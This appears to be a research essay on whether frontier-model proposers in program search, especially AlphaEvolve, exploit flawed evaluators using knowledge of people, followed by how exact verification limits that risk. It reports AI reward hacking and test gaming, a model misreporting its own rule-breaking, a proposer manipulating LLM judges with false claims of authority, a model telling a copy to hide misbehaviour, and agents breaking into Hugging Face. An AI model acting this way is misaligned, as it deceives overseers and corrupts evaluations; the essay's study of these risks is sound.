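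In another audit, a model saw a reward function that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 42 when a user then asked for a random odd number. It almost always gave an even number with the reward function in the prompt and always gave an odd one without it, but it never mentioned the reward. When researchers altered its activations to represent a penalty for even numbers instead, it gave odd answers more often. This shows that a representation of the reward can influence a frozen model's answer without appearing in its text. However, the reward information was in the prompt, as the scores are in program search, and the behaviour was sensitive to small changes in the prompt.

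In one training transcript, the instructions forbade Mythos Preview from using macros (shortcuts that generate code). It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had not. Descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader that the variable might mislead. The model may have learned to expect graders during training, where they were present, and a frozen copy could bring that expectation to a program search.

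None of these experiments put a model through a complete program search. To measure active knowledge there, researchers could run an open model as the proposer on the circle-packing task and record the Jacobian lens readout while it writes each edit. They could then remove the components for words about people, tests and AI, give the modified model the same prompts many times, and compare the programs. If the programs and their scores had the same distribution as before, the removed components had no detectable effect on that task. Researchers would also need to remove unrelated components of the same size, to check that any change didn't come from damaging the model.

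Customers of AlphaEvolve cannot run this test on Gemini, because it requires access to the model's activations, but Google could. The result would apply only to one proposer and one set of prompts. Knowledge outside the J-space might still have an effect, so the result would be evidence that the knowledge is inactive, but not proof.

### Using facts that appeared only in training

Removing a fact from the prompt doesn't prevent a model from using it, because the model may have learned it in training. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023) studied this ability, "out-of-context reasoning", as a possible component of situational awareness. They trained models on descriptions of a test, without examples of how to pass it, and then gave the models the test without the description. The models could pass, which surprised the researchers.

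One danger they describe is that a model could read about jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) during pretraining and later use one on a reward model that is scoring it for safety. The scoring prompt would not need to mention jailbreaks. Their experiments used models that are now old, and success depended on the training data containing many rephrasings of the same facts.

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) took this further by never stating the fact. In one experiment, the training data gave only the distances between an unnamed city and other cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it without seeing the distances again. Models trained on single coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased, and models trained on pairs of inputs and outputs could write down the function relating them. The method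 was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complicated facts.

This makes it harder to keep knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. Someone could delete every document that names a company's code reviewers but leave thousands of code changes, each marked as accepted or rejected. A model might infer the reviewers' habits from the changes alone, much as the other model inferred Paris from the distances.

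The evidence is weaker on whether knowledge stays inactive when a task doesn't require it. In all of these experiments, the test questions required the hidden fact, so the models had a reason to use it. The experiments show that a frozen model can find and use stored knowledge when a task calls for it, but not that it would do so during an unrelated task, such as thinking of Paris while working on a circle-packing problem.

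### When training on code changes how a model treats people

In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The models then sometimes gave hostile or harmful answers in conversations that had nothing to do with programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training conversations asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

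The assistant wrote the same code in both cases, but the code implied different intentions towards the user, so the broader change seems to depend on the model's knowledge of people. A purpose-built optimizer trained to produce flawed programs would learn to produce them, but it has no representation of a betrayed user, so its training could not generalise from one kind of betrayal to another.

In a follow-up study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect is broad but uneven. They tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well while behaving better elsewhere, but found no strong example. They could partly predict how a model would answer a particular question after the narrow training from its activations on that question beforehand, so where the damage appears depends on what the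 model had already learned.

The narrow training changed the model's activations on both the training prompts and the unrelated questions, and the two sets of changes overlapped moderately to strongly. One explanation is that learning the narrow task adjusts something general that the model also uses in conversation. If so, stored knowledge could have an effect even when no coding prompt asks for it.

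Deliberately training a model on bad code is artificial. A November 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to how companies develop models. They first trained a model on synthetic documents that described specific ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training. The model learned to cheat on a large fraction of the tasks. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained, as in emergent misalignment.

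After the researchers gave the model standard safety training, it behaved well in tests that resembled ordinary chat but was still misaligned when it worked as a coding agent. Someone who checked this model only by talking to it would have misjudged how it would act as a proposer.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to four versions of this model on 40 coding prompts. Half of the prompts showed a test that the code had to pass. The others asked for a function for the user's own system and did not mention tests. One asked for a program to check whether a credit card number is valid.

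The researchers made each answer begin with "I" and looked at the readout at that word. In the version with no cheating-related training, words about deception were essentially absent. In the other versions, "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick" appeared on both kinds of prompt, including the one about credit cards. These words appeared even when the model had only read the documents about cheating, before any reinforcement learning. Training on the coding tasks strengthened them, and safety training reduced but did not remove them.

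For program search, this is the most worrying of the results about active knowledge. The weights were frozen during the readings and the prompts were ordinary requests for code, so the knowledge that surfaced came from earlier training. But the readings do not show that every program was bad, and the researchers had given the model documents about cheating that were more specific than most ordinary text. The lens found no signal on prompts that were not about code.

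Training can also lead a model to behave better by using knowledge that no prompt asks for. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during thousands of tasks, asked it to reflect on its principles, and trained it on good answers. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on tasks in which a coding agent had failed to find a bug and inserted one itself, and the model had to write a progress report. On a scale where 1 means presenting the inserted bug as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the ethics-related components that training had added raised the score to 0.22. A proposer with no representation of honesty could not have improved in this way.

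The risk for a frozen proposer therefore depends heavily on what its developers trained it on, which AlphaEvolve's customers cannot inspect. The distinction between a frozen model and one in training would also become less clear if Google DeepMind distilled AlphaEvolve's results back into Gemini. If some of the highest-scoring programs had exploited flaws in their evaluators, and nobody removed those programs, the next proposer would learn from examples of successful cheating.

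## Does knowledge of people help a proposer exploit a flawed evaluator?

Optimizers that knew nothing about people exploited flaws in their evaluators decades before anyone used a frontier model as a proposer, so a proposer doesn't need knowledge of people to game its evaluator. That knowledge could still help it do so faster, or help it find flaws that an optimizer without it would almost never find.

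### Gaming without any knowledge

In digital evolution, a computer copies programs or simulated creatures with random changes and keeps the copies that score well. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in this field. Many describe programs or creatures that scored well in ways the researchers did not want.

Several exploits involve physics simulators. Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim in a simulator that used a simple approximation of movement. The errors built up when anything moved fast, so some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which pushed them through the water at unrealistic speeds. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a system for stopping aircraft on a carrier and got nearly perfect scores almost immediately. The evolved systems applied forces so large that the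 stored number overflowed and became zero, which counted as a very gentle landing.

Optimizers can exploit mistakes in ordinary code just as easily. GenProg repairs buggy programs by evolving them and counting how many tests each version passes. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, it produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order.

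In another case, students at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play a version of tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One student's evolved player won many games by choosing a square extremely far away. The other programs expanded their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. The evolved player had no model of programmers, yet it exploited a weakness that several programmers had independently built in.

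No person would have suggested looking for some of these flaws. An evolved player of the Atari game Q\*bert triggered an unknown bug and raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. Even the original developers, who had worked on a different version of the game, did not know about the bug. A proposer that searched only where programmers usually make mistakes might have missed it.

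Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so we can't use them to estimate how often ignorant optimizers exploit their evaluators. But they do show that it happens with many kinds of flaw.

### When knowledge would speed up the search

Suppose that each proposal has a probability p of exploiting a particular flaw, and that proposals are independent of each other. The chance that at least one of N proposals exploits it is

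1 − (1 − p)^N

In a run of 5,000 proposals, if each has a 1 in 100 chance of hitting the flaw, the search is practically certain to find it, and extra knowledge makes no difference. But if knowledge raises the chance per proposal from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, the chance that the run finds the flaw rises from 0.5% to 99.3%.

A purpose-built optimizer can make up for its lack of knowledge about people by making more proposals, since each one takes little compute. With 5 million proposals, it would also find the one-in-a-million flaw 99.3% of the time. That figure assumes independent proposals, but in practice a program that exploits a flaw slightly may get a slightly higher score and become the parent of programs that exploit it more. This helps the optimizer exploit flaws it can approach gradually, such as a rounding error, but not flaws that require a precise combination of steps before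 the score changes at all.

*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a single program with an inflated score can dominate the choice of parents and make the rest of the search meaningless.

### Loopholes that AlphaEvolve found

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* gives the most detailed account of a frontier proposer gaming its evaluator in mathematics. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and described a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited weaknesses in the set-up instead of solving the problem.

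The first problem Georgiev and colleagues attempted was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself. Mathematicians had already proved that the quantity being maximised cannot exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the overlap numerically, and AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that got impossibly high scores. If they tried again, the researchers would allow only step functions with steps of a fixed size, a restriction that worked well on similar problems.

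Another problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can contain for each possible density of connections. AlphaEvolve returned a set of points, the evaluator joined them with straight lines, and the aim was to make the area underneath as small as possible. But parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it. AlphaEvolve placed its points where the lines cut off the most area, and got an area smaller than the true minimum. The researchers then replaced the straight lines with bounds that never give less than the true area, and the search converged on the correct curve.

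Neither loophole seems to require knowledge of people. The first is the same type of error that Sims's creatures exploited. In the second, any method that moved the points towards a better score would probably have put them in the same places. Both cases show that experts in a subject can write a flawed evaluator for it.

In a third case, the evaluator did not match the written instructions. The task was to cover a square grid with as few rectangular tiles as possible, leaving exactly one uncovered cell in each row and column. The prompt asked for a method that worked for every grid size, but the evaluator tested only sizes that were perfect squares. One evolved program was optimal for all of those sizes but unreliable for others. Telling the proposer what the researchers wanted did not help, because programs were selected by score alone.

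### Guessing what the author forgot to check

A proposer that predicts how people write evaluators could target the gaps they usually leave. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a study of 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments, one participant reported that the system had created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. GenProg's empty list was simple enough to come from random changes to a program. A custom list that returns a false length is much less likely to arise that way, because it takes several coordinated lines of code and has no benefit unless the evaluator checks its length.

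The proposer could have written this code using only its knowledge of Python, or it could have predicted that a person would check the length in the usual way. These two explanations are hard to tell apart, and the mathematician's report does not include what the model was computing at the time.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) used OpenEvolve, an open-source program-search system, to find rules for what a language model should keep in its limited working memory. The evaluator didn't check that a rule kept exactly the permitted number of items, and the search found a program that exploited this. The researchers added the check, corrected the affected programs and retested them.

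In the same project, after more than 1,200 rounds, an edit changed code that the researchers had meant to lock. OpenEvolve did not enforce the lock when it applied edits, and its default prompt did not tell the proposer about it. A better model of the researchers' intentions might have prevented the edit. Knowledge of people can therefore also reduce evaluator gaming, when the proposer uses it to work out what the researchers meant.

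*Let the Barbarians In* (2025) reports that reward hacking was more frequent and subtler when the proposer could rewrite whole files than when it could make only limited edits. In one run, the model deleted the variable that limited how much graphics memory a program could use. With limited edits, the researchers could have put that variable outside the editable section. The edit format doesn't change the knowledge in the model's weights, so the difference came from what the model was allowed to change.

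Knowledge of common mistakes can also help the person who writes the evaluator. Google DeepMind gave the mathematicians a critique agent, a language model with a list of known reward hacks in its prompt. The agent inspected each experiment before it started. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, it was good at finding common hacks, but new ones still often appeared during the search. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes a similar program-search system that still requires users to design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand.

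### Recognising a familiar problem

A proposer that recognises a problem can skip the search for an answer. Georgiev and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on the Hausdorff–Young inequality, a classic result about functions and their frequencies, for which the best function is a bell curve. AlphaEvolve proposed the bell curve immediately or within one or two rounds in every version of the test. The researchers concluded that the model had recognised the formula in the score and recalled the theorem. A traditional optimizer would have adjusted numbers to approach the curve without identifying it.

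The Hardy–Littlewood maximal inequality is less recognisable, and the model did not appear to connect its evaluator with anything in its training data. AlphaEvolve reached 1.5080 without expert hints and about 1.533 with them, while the true value is about 1.5675. The advantage therefore depends on whether the model makes this connection.

A proposer can legitimately solve a problem by recalling a theorem, but the same ability would let it recall a public benchmark's answers or weaknesses. Georgiev and colleagues had to invent a new logic puzzle for one experiment because Gemini seemed to recall the answers to several puzzles from a published book.

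An optimizer that knows nothing about people can also learn to respond to a test, but only through selection. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Charles Ofria on digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. Ofria wanted to stop them from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. He used the same inputs in every test, and the organisms evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed.

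Ofria then randomised the inputs. Some organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication, but only part of the time. One that performed them half of the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still benefit from them afterwards. He eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent. The organisms had evolved to behave differently during his tests without any concept of a test or of Ofria.

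Ofria noticed that something was wrong because replication rates started to rise again. A frontier model could use its knowledge to recognise and game a familiar test the first time it reads the prompt, so there might be no gradual change to alert anyone.

A program search can also collect information about its test set as it runs. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), researchers evolved harnesses, the software that gives a language model its instructions and tools, to make the model write secure code. With one search method, they repeatedly found harnesses that contained the distribution of crashes in the test set. A purpose-built optimizer could have picked up the same regularity from the scores.

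### Persuading a reader

Knowledge of people should matter most when the score depends on a person's judgement. No experiment above includes a human judge, but one by Georgiev and colleagues uses language models to play people.

The puzzle has three guards and three doors, which hide prizes of $0, $100 and $110. One guard always tells the truth, one always lies, and one tells the truth only when asked about the prize behind the first door. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asked the questions and chose a door. Three cheap language models played the guards, and the score was the average prize over all 36 arrangements of guards and doors.

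AlphaEvolve found a logically perfect strategy within minutes. It should have won $110 every time, but it averaged $83 because the cheap models playing the guards could not reliably follow its complicated questions. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The proposer then suggested attacking the simulation instead of playing by the rules of the puzzle. Its next questions asked the guards to act as the truth-teller or claimed a system error. In the final version, it pretended to have the authority to suspend the guards' roles and order them to tell the truth, and it averaged the full $110.

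This is the clearest case of a proposer finding a strategy through knowledge from human text. An optimizer that randomly changed letters in a question would be very unlikely to produce a convincing false claim of authority. The scores also helped, because they rose with most of the attempts and the proposer could see which wording worked. The knowledge is mainly about how language models respond to instructions, but those models learned to respond from text written by people.

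The proposer did not try to hide what it was doing. Its reasoning explained the plan, and its code comments identified the weak guards as the obstacle, so anyone who read them would have understood immediately. The experiment therefore shows that a proposer can manipulate a language model that affects its score, but not that it will also mislead a person who reviews the program.

The result matters for searches in which a language model grades or checks programs. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, a separate agent reads each program that passes the evaluator, and the system does not use the program as a parent if the agent judges that it exploits the evaluator. This catches crude cheating but, as with human reviewers, also favours programs whose flaws the agent misses. A proposer that could predict the agent's judgement would find such programs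 sooner.

A search can also produce something that looks good without persuading anyone. One harness in *Harmony Harness* scored 100 out of 100 on all three measures, including security, over 30 tasks on which the original harness had a combined score of 46.7. But the researchers inspected its work and found that the code was not secure. They recommend judging security on tasks that the search did not optimise for.

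The same concern applies when researchers use program search for safety work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The researchers encountered reward hacking, which they call unintentional, and the evolved probes showed smaller gains on the final test data than in the search scores. Overfitting, in which a program adapts to quirks of its development data, could also explain the difference.

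### Looking for the score outside the task

Optimizers with no knowledge of people have also raised their scores by interfering with the evaluator's files or software. In one GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with target answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files when it ran, and because of how the researchers had written the comparison, that program and all the others then received perfect scores.

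GenProg found this by accident, but a frontier model could look for the answers deliberately. How far it can get depends on what it can do before it submits anything.

The standard proposer only returns one edit per call, so it cannot open a file or run a command to check a guess. Its program can do harm when the evaluator runs it, as GenProg's did, but the operator can run the program in isolation and keep the answers elsewhere. To test 20 guesses about the evaluator, the proposer needs 20 edits, and each leaves a program and a score in the database that someone could examine.

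Knowing where developers usually keep their tests, or what they tend to leave unprotected, is much more useful to an agent with tools than to a proposer that only returns edits, because the agent can test 20 guesses in a single session. It can list files, run programs and use what it finds to decide what to try next. With a network connection, it can also reach computers unrelated to its task.

The best figures on cheating by a recent model come from tests of agents. METR (2026), which independently evaluates AI models, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks. The set had over 100 tasks, each taking a person between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes extracted information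 about hidden tests or expected answers.

METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
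| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and 270 hours is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably.

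GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR also observed substantial situational awareness in the model, and reasoning about the test environment. These findings fit the idea that knowledge helps a model cheat, but they don't establish it, because nobody tested how the model would behave without that knowledge. METR believes that the prompt and the exact wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats.

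In some incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that such behaviour was fairly easy to see. It would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible problems, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

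In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect of knowledge

None of these studies compares proposers with and without knowledge of people on the same flawed evaluator. The digital organisms, AlphaEvolve and GPT-5.6 Sol also differ in their tasks, number of attempts, programming ability and access to files, and any of these could explain differences in how they cheat.

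A direct comparison would need at least two proposers, for example a general language model and a model trained only on code. The general model might find more flaws just because it is better at programming. Researchers could choose models that make similar progress on evaluators without known flaws, but that would not fully remove the problem, since exploiting a flaw may take different skills from solving the task.

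A better design would also vary the flaws. Half of the evaluators would contain mistakes that programmers typically make, such as failing to check the length of a list. The other half would contain flaws that a random procedure had put in unusual places. The researchers would adjust the two sets until a simple random search exploited both equally often. Better programming should help with both sets, while knowledge of how people write evaluators should help mainly with the first. The measure of interest is

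(informed − uninformed on typical flaws) − (informed − uninformed on arbitrary flaws)

Suppose the general model exploits the flaw in 60% of runs with typical flaws and 30% of runs with arbitrary ones, while the code-only model does so in 25% and 15%. The general model's advantage is 35 percentage points on typical flaws and 15 on arbitrary ones. The difference between these advantages, 20 points, would be the estimated effect of knowing what people tend to get wrong. This estimate would probably be too low, because the code-only model would also learn some of this from programmers' habits in code.

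To detect gaming, the researchers would run every high-scoring program through a second, correct evaluator that plays no part in the search. They would record how many proposals each model needed as well as whether it found the flaw, because both models might eventually find it. About 40 runs per condition would usually be enough to distinguish a 20% success rate from a 50% one, but detecting the 20-point effect in the example would take several times as many. Such runs can be cheap. Georgiev and colleagues used a small model to beat the best published result on one simple problem for a few dollars.

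Some runs would need a language-model grader instead of fixed code, because the guard puzzle suggests that the informed proposer's advantage is largest against such a grader. Other runs would include explicit rules about which solutions are off limits, to test whether a proposer that understands the author's intentions uses that understanding to respect them.

The general model might also recognise a planted flaw as a test of its honesty and leave it alone, which would make knowledge of people look less dangerous than it is. Evaluators with real flaws, taken from projects before the developers fixed them, would look more natural. But if the project is public, the model may have read about the flaw during training.

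## When does checking the result make the proposer's knowledge irrelevant?

The strongest case for ignoring a proposer's knowledge of people starts from the fact that a program search delivers a finished program. If someone has verified that program completely, no fact about its author can make it worse. For example, a method that multiplies every pair of matrices correctly does so no matter who wrote it or why.

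Novikov and colleagues make a milder version of this point when they credit automatic evaluation with keeping the language model's incorrect suggestions out of AlphaEvolve's results. They had honest mistakes in mind, but a complete check would stop sabotage just as well. The argument has three premises:

- The check covers every property that the user cares about.
- The proposer cannot influence the check.
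- People use nothing else that the proposer produced.

If all of these hold, the worst a scheming proposer can do is fail to deliver a good program. The argument does not cover mindcrime, which no check on the output can undo.

Users can protect the check by preventing the evolved programs from accessing the scoring code and any stored answers, which GenProg's researchers failed to do.

Covering every property is harder, because people often don't know all of their requirements at the start, and they can't write an evaluator that tests for constraints they haven't thought of yet. The experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide AlphaEvolve towards valid solutions.

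How well the premises hold depends on the task. Google checked AlphaEvolve's matrix method, chip circuit and data-center scheduler in quite different ways.

### Checking 48 multiplications exactly

AlphaEvolve's best-known result multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method needs. The evolved program is a search procedure that returns the method as a table of numbers. Each of the 48 products needs 16 numbers to mix the entries of the first matrix, 16 to mix those of the second, and 16 to distribute the product among the outputs, for a total of 2,304. Once people have the table, they can discard the program and any comments in it.

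Strassen's 2 × 2 method is small enough to check by hand. It uses seven products, which Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, number p₁ to p₇. The top-left entry of the answer is

c₁₁ = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇

Multiplying out each product gives:

| Term | Definition | Multiplied out |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) | a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₁b₂₂ + a₂₂b₁₁ + a₂₂b₂₂ |
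| p₄ | a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) | a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₁₁ |
| −p₅ | −(a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ | −a₁₁b₂₂ − a₁₂b₂₂ |
| p₇ | (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂) | a₁₂b₂₁ + a₁₂b₂₂ − a₂₂b₂₁ − a₂₂b₂₂ |
| Sum | c₁₁ | a₁₁b₁₁ + a₁₂b₂₁ |

Everything else cancels, leaving the same sum that the school method gives. Doing the same for the other three entries completes the proof. The proof holds for all matrices because the expansion never uses the value of any entry. The expansion also keeps every a in front of its b, so the entries can themselves be blocks of numbers.

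A computer does the same bookkeeping for larger cases. Using the lists u, v and w from AlphaTensor's game, a method with R products is correct if and only if, for every entry i of the first matrix, entry j of the second and entry k of the output,

Σ u_t(i) · v_t(j) · w_t(k) = T(i, j, k)

where t runs over the R products and T is the block of 1s and 0s that the game starts from. Mathematicians call these the Brent equations. The 2 × 2 case has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 of them, and the 4 × 4 case has 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096, each with 48 terms. A laptop can check them all almost instantly.

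The equations have to hold exactly, but a search that adjusts numbers in small steps usually only gets close, so AlphaEvolve's evaluator rounds the numbers before checking them. Agreement to ten decimal places would not be a proof, because there might be no exact solution nearby.

The proposer cannot influence this check after the fact. The researchers published the table, and anyone can test it with a few lines of their own code.

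### A correct method that was not the first

Checking a method against the Brent equations can't establish that it is new. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, Novikov and colleagues described Strassen's 1969 algorithm as the best previously known for multiplying complex 4 × 4 matrices. But Kaporin had reported a method with 48 products in *Semi-analytical solution of Brent equations* in 2024. He reduced the number of unknowns in the equations several-fold, then solved them numerically. He also reported 32 products for multiplying a 2 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 5 matrix, which Novikov and colleagues list as an improvement from 33 to 32.

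Gemini does not seem to have copied Kaporin's method. Two methods count as equivalent if a standard set of transformations that preserve correctness turns one into the other. Moran and colleagues proved that no method using only real numbers is equivalent to Kaporin's. But in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) constructed a method that uses only fractions and is equivalent to AlphaEvolve's. AlphaEvolve's method is therefore not equivalent to Kaporin's.

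The correct claim is narrower than the original one. AlphaEvolve found a new method with 48 products, but somebody had already announced a method with that many. The exact check established that AlphaEvolve's method was correct, but the announcement of AlphaEvolve's result got the history wrong.

### Cost and accuracy, which the equations leave out

A method can satisfy all 4,096 equations and still be a poor choice in practice. AlphaEvolve's original version needs complex numbers even if the matrices contain only real ones, and complex arithmetic is slower. The score also counts multiplications but not additions. According to Dumas and colleagues, a direct program for the fraction-only version takes 1,216 operations in addition to its 48 multiplications, while the school method needs only 48 additions and 64 multiplications. They then found a program that takes far fewer operations than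 the direct one. Additions matter less when the entries are large blocks, but for a single 4 × 4 matrix the school method needs far fewer operations.

Rounding error differs too. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and some correct methods amplify the resulting errors more than others. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices*, compare two versions with 48 products. Each time the method splits the matrices into smaller blocks, the bound on the error grows by a factor of about 38.2 in their earlier version and 25.5 in the newer one. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix allows five such splits, so the bounds end up differing by a factor of about

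(38.163 ÷ 25.456)^5 ≈ 7.6

The actual errors can be much smaller than these bounds. The more accurate version also takes somewhat more operations. AlphaEvolve optimised a score that was the same for both versions.

People can close this gap in the check using only the table. Dumas and colleagues calculated the properties they cared about and changed the method to improve them. They did not need to trust Gemini or ask why it had produced these numbers.

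### Proving that a circuit still does its job

Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the code for an arithmetic circuit in the matrix multiplication unit of a TPU, written in Verilog, the language Google uses to describe its chips. The goal was to reduce the circuit's area and power consumption without changing what it calculates. Engineers had already optimised the circuit heavily, but AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits, and Google integrated the change into an upcoming TPU.

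The researchers required the final proposal to pass "robust verification methods" that confirm the circuit still works correctly, and TPU designers validated the change. They don't report the size of the saving or the exact verification method. Chip designers usually use formal equivalence checking, which proves that two circuits give the same outputs for every input.

Suppose a circuit adds two 8-bit numbers and stores the sum in 12 bits. The largest possible sum is 255 + 255 = 510, which fits in 9 bits, so the other three bits are always 0 and a designer can remove them. There are only 65,536 pairs of inputs, so a computer could compare the old and new circuits on all of them.

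Two 32-bit inputs have 2^64 possible pairs of values, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. If the new circuit were wrong for only one pair, a million random tests would have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of finding it. An equivalence checker instead treats the inputs as unknowns and searches for values that make the outputs of the old and new circuits differ. It either finds such values or proves that none exist.

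A proof like this removes most of the reasons to care who wrote the circuit. Even a proposer that knew exactly which tests the designers liked to run could not get a wrong circuit past it. But the proof may rest on an assumption about the inputs. If the removed bits are unnecessary only because the rest of the chip never sends large numbers, someone has to check that it never does. Circuits with equal outputs can also differ in other ways. One may use more power on certain inputs, and attackers sometimes recover secrets by measuring a chip's power use.

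Neither limit seems serious for a small rewrite that only deletes bits, but they could matter more for designs that are harder to understand. In a May 2026 review by Novikov and colleagues, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean describes an AlphaEvolve circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of TPUs. The review does not explain how Google checked the circuit or specify whether it is the one from 2025. Engineers have to depend more on the proof when a design makes less sense to them.

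### Testing a scheduler on samples

Google's Borg system decides which machine in a data center runs each job. A machine can run out of memory while it still has free processors, which are then stranded because no further job fits. AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for ranking machines so that this happens less often.

Let x be the fraction of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would use, and y the fraction of its free memory. The rule is

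score = −(x + y + x/y + y/x)

and Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. The last two terms are smallest when x and y are equal, so the rule favours machines on which the job uses up both resources at the same rate. The first two favour machines with plenty of room. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory:

| Free on the machine | x | y | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 processors, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3 |
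| 4 processors, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | −4.875 |
| 16 processors, 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | −2.25 |

The job goes to the largest machine. The middle one scores worst because the job would take half of its processors but leave most of its memory free, and other jobs might then be unable to use that memory.

A scheduler's quality depends on which jobs people submit, so no equation can prove it good. Novikov and colleagues scored candidates in a simulator that replayed past snapshots of Google's workloads, then tested the best one on recent workloads not used in the search. It beat the rule then in production, so Google deployed it across all of its data centers, where measurements agreed with the simulator. The new rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, and it had been in production for more than a year when Google announced it.

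One complete guarantee is that the rule cannot send a job to a machine that lacks the memory for it. Borg first works out which machines can run the job, and the rule only ranks those, so the worst it can do is waste capacity.

Sampling gives weaker assurance for everything else. If a rule never fails in n representative tests, we can be about 95% confident that it fails in less than 3/n of cases, or 0.03% after 10,000 tests. Making the tests representative is difficult because next year's jobs may not resemble last year's. A new rule that does well on average can also do worse than the old one in a minority of data centers.

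If a job requested no memory, y would be 0 and x/y would divide by zero, a case that ordinary workloads might never have tested. Borg may rule out such jobs or handle them separately, but the rule is so short that a reader can find the problem in a few seconds.

The function's short length and limited inputs protect Google more than the number of tests does. The function receives four numbers and combines them into two fractions, so engineers can draw all its behaviour in one picture, as Novikov and colleagues do. It has no input for the date, the job's owner or whether it is running in the simulator, so it can't behave differently in tests and in real use, whatever its proposer knew. AlphaEvolve can also evolve programs of several hundred lines, for which no such picture exists.

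### Names, comments and explanations

The argument from verification also requires that nobody uses the parts of the proposer's output that the check doesn't cover, which is rarely true. Companies want readable code. *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) presents readable code as part of what customers get, and Novikov and colleagues say that proposing circuit changes in Verilog fosters trust among engineers. That trust comes partly from reading the code, and a test does not check whether readers will understand the code correctly.

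The scheduler's code has misleading variable names. It calls the two fractions "cpu_residual" and "mem_residual", but a residual is normally what remains, and these numbers are the shares that the job would use up. Someone who reused the function and trusted the names could easily get the ranking backwards. There is no reason to suspect deception, and the names may come from the older rule that the search started with. The simulator would have given the function the same score under any names.

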